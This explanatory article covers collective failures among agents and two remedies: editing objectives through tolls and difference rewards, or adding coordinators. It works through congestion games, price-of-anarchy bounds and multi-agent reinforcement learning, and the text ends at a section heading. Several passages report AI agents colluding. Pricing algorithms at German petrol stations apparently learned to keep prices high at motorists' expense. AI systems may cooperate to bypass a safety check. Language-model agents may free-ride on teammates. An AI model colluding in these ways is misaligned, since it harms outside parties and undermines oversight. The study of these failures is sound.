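# Preventing collective failures among agents: changing their objectives or adding a coordinator

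## What is a collective failure, and what are the two fixes?

A collective failure occurs when each agent acts sensibly by its own measure but the group does worse than it could have. The agents may be drivers, firms, or computer programs that learn from rewards or act on somebody's behalf. A designer has two broad options for preventing such a failure. The first is objective editing, which changes what each agent pays, is rewarded for, or is told to pursue. The second is to add a coordinator, which is something outside the agents that sets the order of moves, allocates resources, passes on information, or decides for them. Schedulers, markets, and communication protocols are all coordinators.

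### Two roads

In the standard small example, a large number of drivers travel from one town to another, and each has a negligible effect on travel times. They can take either of two roads. The first always takes 1 hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it is quick when nearly empty and takes 1 hour when everyone uses it.

Roughgarden (2020) shows in *Resource Augmentation* that the drivers settle only when all of them are on the second road, where every trip then takes an hour. If a small share ε of them took the first road, they would spend 1 hour on it while the second road took only 1 − ε hours, so they would switch. Everyone taking the second road is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

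The social cost is the sum of all agents' real costs. It excludes tolls, because they only move money. With a share x of the drivers on the second road, the social cost is x · x for them plus (1 − x) · 1 for the rest. At the equilibrium this equals 1. The sum changes at the rate 2x − 1, so it is lowest at x = ½, where it equals ¼ + ½ = 0.75. Half the drivers still need an hour and the other half need 30 minutes, so nobody is slower than before. But this split isn't stable, because any driver on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching to the second.

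A driver who joins the second road considers only the x hours their own trip will take. But the driver also slightly delays everybody already there, and those delays add up to another x hours. An effect on other people that nobody pays for or gets compensated for is an externality. Pigou gave the classic account of such "services or disservices" in *The Economics of Welfare*, and the example of the two roads is also his. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou introduced the example in 1920 to support a claim about industries with rising costs, dropped it after criticism, and never saw it as the start of a theory of congestion. Transport economists took it up in the 1950s.

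The price of anarchy measures how bad a collective failure is by dividing the social cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible social cost. For the two roads it is 1 / 0.75, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size, as long as the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic.

That ceiling depends on travel times being linear in traffic. If the second road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, it stays fast until it is nearly full, the best split gives an average travel time of about 0.28 hours, and the ratio is about 3.5. Roughgarden shows that the ratio grows without limit as the power rises. Whether the roads need a fix also depends on the amount of traffic. On the original two roads, *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) puts the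 ratio at exactly 1 up to half a unit of traffic. It peaks at 4/3 with one unit and falls back towards 1 as traffic grows further.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A smaller game isolates the conflict between private and common interest. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each pair of numbers gives the row agent's gain, then the column agent's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
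| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if it defects). Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes built a general definition from these two features in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). In a social dilemma, each individual gets more by defecting regardless of what the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The two-road example doesn't quite fit this definition, because if every driver took the first road, each would still spend an hour, as in the jam. The drivers need to split between the roads, and the split helps all of them only if they take turns, so that each averages 45 minutes.

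### Miscoordination, social dilemmas and collusion

The prisoner's dilemma describes only some collective failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on how far the agents' objectives overlap and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents whose goals are compatible, such as two agents blocking one doorway. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, which tell cars to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. An image-reading model described each scene to both. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while copies without the special training failed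 in 2 of 40. The experimenters deliberately gave the copies conflicting rules, so the 77.5% doesn't estimate how often real vehicles would fail. The result does show that agents following different conventions can fail to coordinate, even when each convention works well on its own.

Hammond and colleagues define the term more narrowly, for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, such as teammates who win or lose a prize together. They allow that it also happens when agents' interests largely overlap. The doorway case doesn't meet the narrow definition because each agent would rather go first, but both prefer either order to standing there.

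In a social dilemma, each agent gains from an act that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. Dawes illustrates this with numbers for the shared pasture that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Ten bulls on the common weigh 1,000 pounds each. If one herdsman adds an eleventh, each bull has less grass to eat and weighs only 900 pounds. That herdsman now has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the herd as a whole has shrunk from 10,000 pounds to 9,900, and the other nine bulls have each lost 100 pounds.

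Hammond and colleagues treat this as one instance of conflict, a much wider category. They use the word for any outcome, among agents with partly opposed interests, that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone. Wars, lawsuits and extortion are examples. The jam on the two roads also counts, even without turn-taking, because half the drivers could save time without delaying the others.

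Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group. If the agents in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are two petrol stations, and "cooperate" means "keep the price high", then the outcome 2, 2 is a cartel, and motorists, who don't appear in the table, pay more for petrol. Something like this seems to have happened in Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite an investigation which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. They take the results as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

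Selfish programs can cooperate when a game is repeated, even though defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) uses a condition from repeated-game theory that cooperation survives if the one-off gain from deviating is no larger than the loss from the punishment that follows. With the payoffs above, suppose that one defection leads to mutual defection forever. The defector gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round. If each round is worth δ times the one before it, the later losses add up to δ / (1 − δ), which is at least 1 whenever δ is at least ½. Agents that value the next round at least half as much as the present one can therefore keep the price up without communicating.

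The same threat would save the pasture. Whether it is welcome depends on how it affects people outside the game. Under Sivachandran and Paleja's definition, colluding agents earn more than they would at the Nash equilibrium, while a third party is worse off than it would be there. Ostrom (2009) notes more generally that gangs and cartels are forms of collective action, just as charities are. Simply making agents more cooperative may therefore resolve a social dilemma in one setting but create a cartel in another.

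The word "collusion" is also used in different ways. Hammond and colleagues use it for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including cooperation to bypass a safety check. A talk listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* uses it for coalitions inside a team that pursue side goals at the expense of the team's objective.

The distinctions also matter for forecasting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict or collusion, where more capable agents may make the outcome worse because their objectives are at odds with the result people want. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) analyzes collective failures by starting from flawed metrics rather than incentives. In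 one of its models, each agent changes a system by an amount that would be harmless alone, but the combined changes move the system past the point where the metric still tracks the goal.

### Telling the two fixes apart

Objective editing changes the agents' payoffs but not their available actions. Suppose each defector in the prisoner's dilemma is fined 2. A lone defector now gets 1 instead of 3, and mutual defection gives each agent −1. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and any fine above 1 would have the same effect. Dawes says that such a situation is no longer a social dilemma.

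Dawes worries about who changes the payoffs and how much that costs, since somebody has to fund the rewards or the police. Society can end up with universal cooperation and still be poorer than if people had cooperated freely. In the table, mutual cooperation is worth 2 more in total than mutual defection, so if enforcement costs more than 2 a round, the pair would be better off with mutual defection.

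Designers of artificial agents have an advantage over governments. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) compares them with antitrust regulators, who can only add penalties to whatever firms already want. The designer of a group of learning programs writes each program's reward from scratch, so there are no existing private interests to overcome and no need for auctions or similar devices to get honest answers. This holds only if the designer controls all the agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that changing objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested companies build the agents independently.

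A coordinator leaves the payoffs alone and changes another part of the situation, such as who makes the decisions or the order of moves. A dispatcher who decides for the drivers can send half the cars down each of the two roads, which achieves the cost of 0.75 directly, and can rotate the drivers so that they all share the benefit. A mediator is a voluntary version that acts only for the agents that choose to delegate to it. A traffic light changes the order of moves.

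A coordinator can also remove an action, and sometimes that alone fixes the failure. Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate this with Braess's paradox. In their example, a network has two routes, each made of one road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. When an instantaneous shortcut opens between the two roads that slow with traffic, every driver takes both of those roads, and every trip takes 2 hours. An authority that closes the shortcut shortens each trip by half an hour without changing how travel time depends on traffic on the remaining roads.

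Supplying information is the smallest intervention a coordinator can make, and how much it helps depends on the kind of failure. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences need only one announcement. One agent says what it will do, the others act accordingly, and none has a reason to lie or deviate. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an announcement doesn't help agents that care only about the payoffs in the table, because defecting still gives each of them a payoff 1 higher.

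Others have drawn much the same distinction. In classifying the rules that make up an institution, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005) separates payoff rules from rules on choices, information and the aggregation of decisions, among others. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues treat the prevention of collusion as an intervention on a game. Hammond and colleagues list the possible targets as the agents' actions, observations or rewards. Changing the rewards is objective editing, while a coordinator changes the actions or observations.

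Many real fixes have features of both types, and their names are a poor guide to which type they are. An outside authority sets a toll, but drivers keep the same roads and still choose for themselves. Only the price of each choice changes, so a toll is objective editing done from outside. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* also changes payoffs, despite its title. It raises the cost of using a road and counts the increase as a real cost. On two parallel roads with linear costs, this lowers the worst ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19. For Pigou's pair, it removes the loss entirely. For example, if the second road took more than an hour once over half the traffic was on it, half the drivers would stay away and nobody would suffer the extra delay, so a payoff change that abrupt works much like a quota.

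A market also changes what people pay, but it is better described as a coordinator that works through prices. Trading determines who gets what and at what price, so the price doesn't depend on a designer's estimate of the harm. McDonald recounts how Pigou's critic Frank Knight applied this idea to the two roads in 1924, showing that a private firm that owned the congested road would set an efficient price for its use, making a corrective tax unnecessary. A driver might not notice any difference between Knight's charge and Pigou's tax, but an owner seeking profit sets Knight's charge, whereas a government has to work out the right figure for Pigou's tax.

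An institution that imposes fines combines both fixes. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* classifies sanctions separately from monitoring and auditing, but a sanction deters little unless someone detects the offence. In a prisoner's dilemma with fines, the average penalty for defecting is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose defecting gains an agent 1, the fine is 4, and the agents care about average results. If an inspector catches one defection in five, the average penalty is 0.8, which is less than the gain, so both agents go on defecting. If the inspector catches one in three, the same fine gives an average penalty of 1.33, and both cooperate.

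## How does a toll correct selfish choices, and when does it backfire?

The standard remedy for the jam on the two roads is to charge each driver for the delay they cause others. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) traces the idea from Pigou and Knight to Beckmann and colleagues, who proved in 1956 that such a charge always makes the flow with the lowest total travel time an equilibrium. The result assumes that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and that all drivers put the same monetary value on their time. If either assumption fails, the same charge can make traffic worse than it would be with no toll.

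### The marginal-cost toll

Suppose that x drivers use a road and each trip takes c(x) hours, so together they spend x · c(x) hours. One more driver adds about c(x) + x · c′(x) hours to this total, where c′(x) is how fast the travel time grows with traffic. The first term is the new driver's own trip, and the second is the externality, the delay to everybody else. The marginal-cost toll equals the second term.

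With this toll in place, drivers compare roads by the whole sum, and at equilibrium the sum is equal on all roads in use. The flow that minimizes total travel time has the same property, because if the sum were higher on one road than on another, moving a few drivers from the first to the second would reduce the total.

On the two roads, this gives a toll of zero on the first, where the slope is zero, and a toll of x on the second, where the slope is 1. A driver on the second road now faces x in travel time plus x in toll, so drivers switch roads until 2x equals 1, the travel time on the first. Half of them move to the first road, the toll is equivalent to half an hour, and the social cost falls from 1 to 0.75.

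The toll alone leaves no driver better off. Those on the second road spend 30 minutes travelling and pay the equivalent of another 30, while the others still spend an hour. The entire saving of 0.25 goes to whoever collects the toll, so drivers benefit only if the money comes back to them in some form. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite a proof that, if the payments count as a real cost, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement on any network with linear travel times.

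The toll also works when drivers can stay at home. In an example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), a single road takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it, and drivers differ in how much they value the trip. Without a toll, half of them travel. Under the marginal-cost toll, only the third who value the trip most travel, which is the best outcome. These numbers follow if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour. The traveller who values the trip least then values it at 1 − x, which must equal x without the toll and 2x with it, because the toll adds another x. The total value of the trips minus the time spent on them rises from 1/8 to 1/6.

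An authority could instead pay drivers half an hour's worth of money to take the first road, which would produce the same split. In *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021) prove that subsidies offer a better guarantee than tolls if the authority caps both at the same fraction of travel time and all users respond alike. Here, the toll is 100% of the 30-minute trip it applies to, but the subsidy is only 50% of an hour-long trip.

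### Fixed tolls and wrong forecasts

An authority can set a toll that rises and falls with traffic if it knows how much traffic is on the road, how quickly travel time there grows as traffic increases, and what an hour is worth to drivers. It doesn't need to know where drivers are going or what the rest of the network looks like.

Setting a fixed toll is harder, because the authority has to predict the traffic. Suppose it expects a quarter of a unit on the two roads. All of that traffic should take the second road, so the formula gives a toll of a quarter of an hour. If a full unit arrives instead, three-quarters of it takes the second road, and the social cost is 0.81 instead of 0.75. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues point out that a fixed toll of half an hour is right for any amount of traffic, because it is too low to push anyone onto the first road when traffic is light and keeps the second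 road at half a unit when traffic is heavy.

Tolls that are right at every level of demand provably exist on every network where travel times have the form t + a · x^β, with the same power β on all roads, although some of the tolls may have to be negative. For any other travel-time function, there is a pair of parallel roads for which no single toll is right at every level of demand.

Tolls based on a bad traffic forecast can also do harm. In one example, Braess's network has its shortcut open, and the authority expects one unit of traffic. It sets a toll equivalent to an hour of travel time on each of the two roads that slow with traffic. If only half a unit arrives, the tolls keep drivers off the shortcut and each trip takes 1.25 hours. Without tolls, everyone would have used the shortcut and arrived in 1 hour.

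Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues call this one-hour toll the marginal-cost toll for one unit of traffic. But one hour is x times the slope in the untolled jam, where both roads carry all the traffic. At the best flow for one unit, each road carries half of it, so the toll should be half an hour. A half-hour toll would have done no harm when only half a unit arrived. The authority has to calculate a fixed toll from the traffic flow it wants, which it can't observe until the toll is in place.

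Forecast errors are more serious for mechanisms that add delay to a road instead of charging money. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) studies such mechanisms when they receive a forecast of demand. It shows that with many small users, in settings more general than a network with one origin and one destination, any mechanism that is optimal under a perfect forecast loses its entire worst-case benefit if the forecast is even slightly wrong.

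### Drivers who weigh money differently

Drivers differ in how much time they would give up to save money. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) represents this with a price sensitivity s. A driver's cost is the travel time plus s times the toll, so drivers with a higher s would give up more time to avoid the same toll. The marginal-cost toll is optimal if s is 1 for everyone.

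When all drivers on the two roads have the same sensitivity s, they settle where x + s · x = 1, so the share on the second road is 1/(1 + s). Two-thirds of them stay on that road when s = 0.5, because the toll is too weak, and only a third stay when s = 2, because it is too strong. The social cost is about 0.78 in both cases, so misjudging sensitivity by a factor of two in either direction loses only a small part of the toll's benefit.

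One of the two errors is riskier than the other when traffic is lighter. With half a unit of traffic, everyone should take the second road, and without a toll everyone does, at a social cost of 0.25. If s = 0.5, no one changes roads. If s = 2, a third of a unit stays on the second road and the remaining sixth spends an hour on the first. The social cost rises to about 0.28, so this toll is worse than none.

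If all drivers have the same sensitivity s and the authority knows it, the authority can divide the toll by s and restore the optimum. Usually it will know only a range. For parallel roads that all carry traffic and have linear travel times, *Carrots or Sticks?* (2019) gives the best multiplier for the marginal-cost toll as 1/√(S_L · S_U), where S_L and S_U are the lowest and highest sensitivities. For a range from 0.5 to 2 the multiplier is 1, which fits the example, where the losses at the two ends of that range are equal.

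In *Utilizing Information Optimally to Influence Distributed Network Routing*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019) calculate how much it would help to have more information. They consider two parallel roads with linear travel times and sensitivities between 1 and 10, and look for the best scaled marginal-cost toll in each case.

| What the authority knows | Bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|
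| Nothing (no toll) | 1.33 |
| Range of sensitivities | 1.18 |
| Range and average | 1.14 |
| Range and the travel-time functions of both roads | 1.09 |
| Range, average and both functions | 1.05 |
| Both functions and the full spread of sensitivities | 1 |

In the worst case, then, knowing the roads helps more than knowing drivers' average sensitivity. But knowing the average helps more when it is close to either end of the range, because nearly all drivers must then have almost the same sensitivity.

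### Networks on which a toll makes traffic worse

Differences in drivers' sensitivity to tolls can cause more harm than a toll that is just too high or too low. Brown and Marden show this on Braess's network with the shortcut open, next to a separate road that always takes 3 hours. Without tolls, the two units of traffic split evenly between the two ordinary routes, every trip takes 2 hours, and the total travel time is 4.

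Now the authority charges the marginal-cost toll, which is x on each of the roads that slow with traffic. One unit of drivers has s = 1 and the other ignores tolls (s = 0). The drivers who ignore tolls take the shortcut, which uses both tolled roads, and their trips take 2 hours. A sensitive driver on an ordinary route would also spend 2 hours and would pay a toll worth another hour. The separate road takes 3 hours and has no toll, so it is equally good for that driver. If all the sensitive drivers take the separate road, no one gains by switching, and total travel time is 2 + 3 = 5, or 25% more than without tolls. If every driver had s = 1, the toll would have changed nothing and the total would have stayed at 4.

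A better formula can't rule out such cases. Brown and Marden consider tolls that an authority computes for each road using only that road's traffic and travel-time function. The network can have any shape, and drivers' sensitivities can vary and be arbitrarily close to zero. Under these conditions, any toll that improves the worst-case ratio must increase total travel time on some network with some mix of drivers. The theorem doesn't show how common these networks are. It also doesn't apply to an authority that knows the whole network, the demand and every driver's sensitivity, which can always compute fixed tolls that produce the best flow.

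Tolls are safer on parallel roads, where routes share no segments. Brown and Marden prove that on such roads a scaled marginal-cost toll never increases total travel time if its multiplier is at most 1/S_U. To stay within that limit, the authority has to set the toll as though every driver were as sensitive to tolls as the most sensitive one.

This caution makes the toll weaker. With linear travel times and sensitivities from 1 to 10, the formula for the safe toll guarantees a ratio of about 1.25. The toll that gives the 1.18 in the table has a multiplier of about 0.23, more than twice the safe limit of 0.1. The higher multiplier improves the worst case, but the toll will sometimes do harm.

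Very large tolls can reduce the effect of mixed sensitivity. If the authority charges M times the sum of a road's travel time and its marginal-cost toll, a driver with sensitivity s faces a cost equal to the travel time plus s · M times that sum. When M is large, the first term hardly matters, and multiplying the sum by s doesn't change which road is cheapest. On the two roads with M = 10, about 55% of drivers choose the second road if s = 0.5 and about 51% do if s = 2. The social cost is within 0.003 of the optimum in both cases.

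In their comparison of tolls and subsidies, Ferguson and colleagues prove that sufficiently large tolls can remove the effect of mixed sensitivity in this way, but that subsidies of any size can't. But even the uncongested first road now carries a toll worth 10 hours to a driver with s = 1, so most people would stay at home. No finite M works if drivers' sensitivity can be arbitrarily close to zero, so this approach doesn't contradict Brown and Marden's theorem.

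All these ratios describe worst cases. *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games* (Wu and Möhring, 2021) reviews studies of real traffic data and reports that measured inefficiency is far below the theoretical bounds. It also proves that small changes in travel costs can change the ratio only slightly, so a toll has to be large to change it much.

### A small number of users

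So far we have assumed that each driver has a negligible effect on the others, which is a poor description of a few large jobs sharing some computers, or of trucks on a narrow street. With a finite number of users, the last of x users to join a road delays each of the other x − 1, so the marginal-cost toll is (x − 1) times the delay that user adds to each trip. If a road takes as many hours to travel as it has users, the toll is equivalent to x − 1 hours.

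Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculate the price of anarchy for this setting in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*. Their "local" tolls depend only on the road being tolled, while their "global" tolls can depend on the whole network and on every user's possible routes.

| Highest power in the travel time | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
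| 1 (linear) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 | 15 |

The marginal-cost toll, which was perfect for a large crowd of identical drivers, is worse than no toll in every row.

A game with three users shows where the 2.5 comes from. Each user has two roads of their own, a left road and a right road, and every road takes as many hours as it has users. If everyone uses their own pair, each spends 2 hours and the total is 6. But each user can instead take the left road of the next user in the circle and the right roads of both other users. If all three do this, every left road has one user and every right road has two, so each user spends 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours and the total is 15. A user who went back to their own pair would be the second user on the left road and the third on the right, and would still spend 2 + 3 = 5 hours. So nobody gains by switching,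 even though the total is 15/6 = 2.5 times what it would be if everyone used their own pair.

The ratio can't be any higher with linear travel times. Take roads like those in the example, and let u be the number of users on a road at equilibrium and v the number at the optimum. The total travel time is the sum of u² over all roads at equilibrium and the sum of v² at the optimum. If a user switched to their route at the optimum, each road on it would take at most u + 1 hours, and at equilibrium no such switch would shorten the user's trip. Adding this up over all users shows that the total time at equilibrium is at most the sum of v(u + 1) over all roads. For whole numbers, v(u + 1) is never more than (5/3)v² + (1/3)u². So the total time at equilibrium is at most 5/3 of the optimal total plus 1/3 of itself, which makes it at most 2.5 times the optimal total.

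Paccagnan and colleagues show the harm from marginal-cost tolls in an example with only two users. Each user can take a direct route of one road or a detour of three roads, the last of which is the other user's direct road. Again, each road takes as many hours as it has users. In the worst equilibrium, the users' combined travel time is 2 hours without tolls and 6 hours with them.

If both go direct, each spends 1 hour. If both take the detour, no two users share a road, and each spends 3 hours. Without a toll, this second arrangement doesn't last, because a user who switched to their direct road would share it with the other user and spend only 2 hours. With the toll, the shared road costs 2 hours plus a toll of 1, so switching saves nothing and both can remain on the detour. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that 3 is also the upper limit by adding up the users' tolled costs, much as above.

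The toll fails here because it penalizes users for joining an occupied road, which they must do to move towards the better arrangement. In the three-user game, it makes the bad equilibrium more stable. Staying and switching back each cost a user 5 without the toll, but with it staying costs 7 and switching back costs 8.

The toll does ensure that the best arrangement is always an equilibrium, because it makes each user's cost equal to what they add to the social cost. Without tolls, Christodoulou and colleagues note, even the best equilibrium can have a social cost about 1.577 times the optimum. A marginal-cost toll would therefore work well if something else led users to the best equilibrium, but by itself it does nothing to get them out of a bad one.

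A flat fee per road corrects the selfish choices in both examples. In the three-user game, the bad arrangement uses three roads per user and the good one uses two, so any positive fee makes switching back worthwhile. Paccagnan and colleagues find that the best fixed local tolls guarantee a ratio of 2.15 for linear travel times, and that letting the tolls vary with traffic improves this to 2.012. In both cases the authority needs to know only how each road responds to traffic.

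To reach 2, the authority needs to know the whole network and the routes open to each user. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that, unless P = NP, no toll computable in a practical amount of time can guarantee less. The same limit applies to a planner who assigns every route. The paper's method first solves an easier problem in which the number of users on each road follows a Poisson distribution with average x. The expected cost of a road is then x² + x, compared with x² for exactly x users. The ratio is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2.

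Users may not often get stuck in the worst equilibria. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove that in any game that reaches the worst-case ratio, every user is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their optimal one. This holds without tolls, with marginal-cost tolls and with the best local tolls. The two-user game is an example, since staying and switching both cost 3. If one user switches, the other faces a cost of 5 on the detour and 1 on the direct road, and will switch too. Hill and colleagues conclude that such equilibria are probably rare and that some randomness in users' choices may be enough to avoid them. But less extreme equilibria can be both stable and inefficient, as the three-user game with tolls shows.

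More users help only under certain conditions. If the network stays the same while the number of users grows and each one's effect shrinks towards zero, the equilibria approach those of the large-crowd model, and the marginal-cost toll becomes optimal again. Paccagnan and Gairing warn that this may take a very large number of users. Their own tolls guarantee much better than a factor of 2 when each user adds little to the travel time. If each user adds at most a share q of the time a lone user would need on the road, total travel time in the worst equilibrium is at most 1 + q times the optimum. With a share of 1%, that is at most 1% above the optimum.

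## How are the rewards of learning agents edited, and with what result?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have earned higher rewards. The designer writes the rule that produces the number, so editing that rule serves the same purpose as a toll without anyone paying money. Some edits change which behaviour earns the most, while others only make the highest-earning behaviour easier to find, which does not help in a social dilemma.

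### The difference reward

Suppose ten agents choose between two roads. The first always takes 1 unit of time, and the second takes x/10 units when x agents use it. If each agent minimizes its own travel time, all ten can end up on the second road, where each spends 1 unit and the total is 10.

The difference reward pays an agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. On the roads the results are costs, so the reward becomes a charge. The x agents on the second road have a total cost of x²/10, which would be (x − 1)²/10 without one of them. Each agent on the second road is therefore charged the difference, (2x − 1)/10, and each agent on the first road is charged 1.

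With five agents on the second road, each has a cost of 0.9 and no reason to leave. A sixth would have a cost of 1.1, so nobody joins them. Five is the only number at which no agent gains by switching roads, and it gives the lowest possible total cost, 2.5 + 5 = 7.5.

This charge is the marginal-cost toll for a finite group. It is the sum of x/10, the agent's own travel time, and (x − 1)/10, the total delay the agent causes the other x − 1 agents, at 1/10 each. Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of a broader method, in which the designer replaces an agent's goal instead of adding a charge to it.

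Difference rewards provably align each agent with the group. An agent's difference reward is the group's result minus the result the group would get without that agent. The agent cannot affect the subtracted term, so any move that raises its difference reward raises the group's result by the same amount. The best arrangement for the group is therefore always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise its own reward by changing its move.

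The difference reward can also preserve bad equilibria. In the earlier game with a direct road and a detour, it can leave both users stuck on the detour, just as the toll can.

### Why subtract anything?

Rewarding every agent with the group's whole result would create the same incentives. But in a large group, this shared reward changes mostly because of what the others do, so an agent can hardly tell whether its own action helped. Subtracting the result the group would have had without the agent removes much of the variation caused by the others.

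Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested reward editing with 168 agents that each choose one night of the week to visit a bar. In one version, the y visitors on a given night have a combined enjoyment of y · e^(−y/6), which is highest when six come. Seven nights of six would take only 42 agents, so the best plan is to send six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total enjoyment of about 13.2.

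An obvious reward is an equal share of the night's enjoyment, e^(−y/6). That share is always larger on an emptier night, so selfish agents spread out until each night has 24, and total enjoyment is only about 3.1. Under the difference reward, an agent in the crowd of 132 earns almost nothing. Its reward for joining a group of six would be slightly negative, because a seventh visitor lowers that night's total, so it stays in the crowd. Averaged over 50 runs, agents with the difference reward reached the best possible performance. Agents with the shared reward did worse, and those with equal shares did worst.

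The best plan is not very fair to the 132 programs. That doesn't matter when the programs have no interests of their own, but it would if each one represented a customer.

Wolpert and Tumer also tested the idea on simulated data networks. Some routers learned from an approximate difference reward, while others selfishly sent each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet. Although the selfish routers had exact information about the load everywhere and the learners had only estimates, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with selfish routing. The learners also almost always avoided Braess's paradox, in which adding a link makes everyone slower.

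In these examples, the designer has a formula for the group's result and can remove an agent from it to calculate the result without that agent. At the bar, an agent needs to know only how many came on the night it chose. The calculation is harder for a fire, because no formula gives the damage that would have occurred without one crew.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) uses a simulator that can return to any earlier moment. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. After each step, the simulator replays the step without one agent's water or firebreak, and that agent's reward is the extra burning in the replay. The main measure is a burn score, which is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map.

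| Reward during training | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team result, shared by all | 26.6% |
| Number of cells treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward by replay | 20.9% |

The difference reward beat both alternatives with each of the eight random seeds. It also stayed ahead when Moghaddasi changed the rules about water and firebreaks.

The replay has to use the same random events as the original step. When the fire's random spread differed between the original and the replay, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger, and 46.9% of the sampled rewards were negative, even though treating a cell never increases burning in this simulator.

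Replaying only one step also leaves later effects out of the reward. A crew gets no reward when it digs a firebreak that will stop the fire ten steps later. Two agents that treat the same cells in the same way both get zero, because removing either one changes nothing. Agents can also go unrewarded when a task needs several of them at once. If moving a log takes three robots, the first to arrive gets no reward because its arrival alone doesn't change the result.

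### Estimating what would have happened

Most environments can't be rewound to try a different action, so designers often train a second neural network, called a critic, to estimate each agent's contribution. The critic learns to predict the team's future reward. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction across all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one.

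In the wildfire simulator, agents that learned from such a critic had a burn score of 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward. Moghaddasi then checked four critics against full replays. Their predictions explained over 90% of the variation in the team's reward, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic learns only from the outcomes of actions that agents actually took, so it can fit its data well and still be badly wrong about the alternatives. The test covers one kind of critic in one simulator, but it shows that accurate predictions of the team's result are weak evidence that the credit is accurate.

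Teams of language models are easier to rewind because a replay only has to restore the text written so far. The computation goes into generating the alternative text. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, want to use counterfactual credit to stop agents from free-riding on their teammates, but they think the simple version takes too much computation for long outputs. They use comparisons that need less computation, and the system can often calculate these from text it has already generated.

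Removing an agent to measure its contribution can also distort the measurement. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region and another combines their findings. The paper tries rewarding an agent based on how the report's quality changes when its findings are deleted and the report is written again. That change depends partly on how well the combining agent handles a kind of incomplete input it hasn't seen before. If it compensates well for the missing findings, the agent that produced them will seem to contribute little.

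### Potential-based shaping

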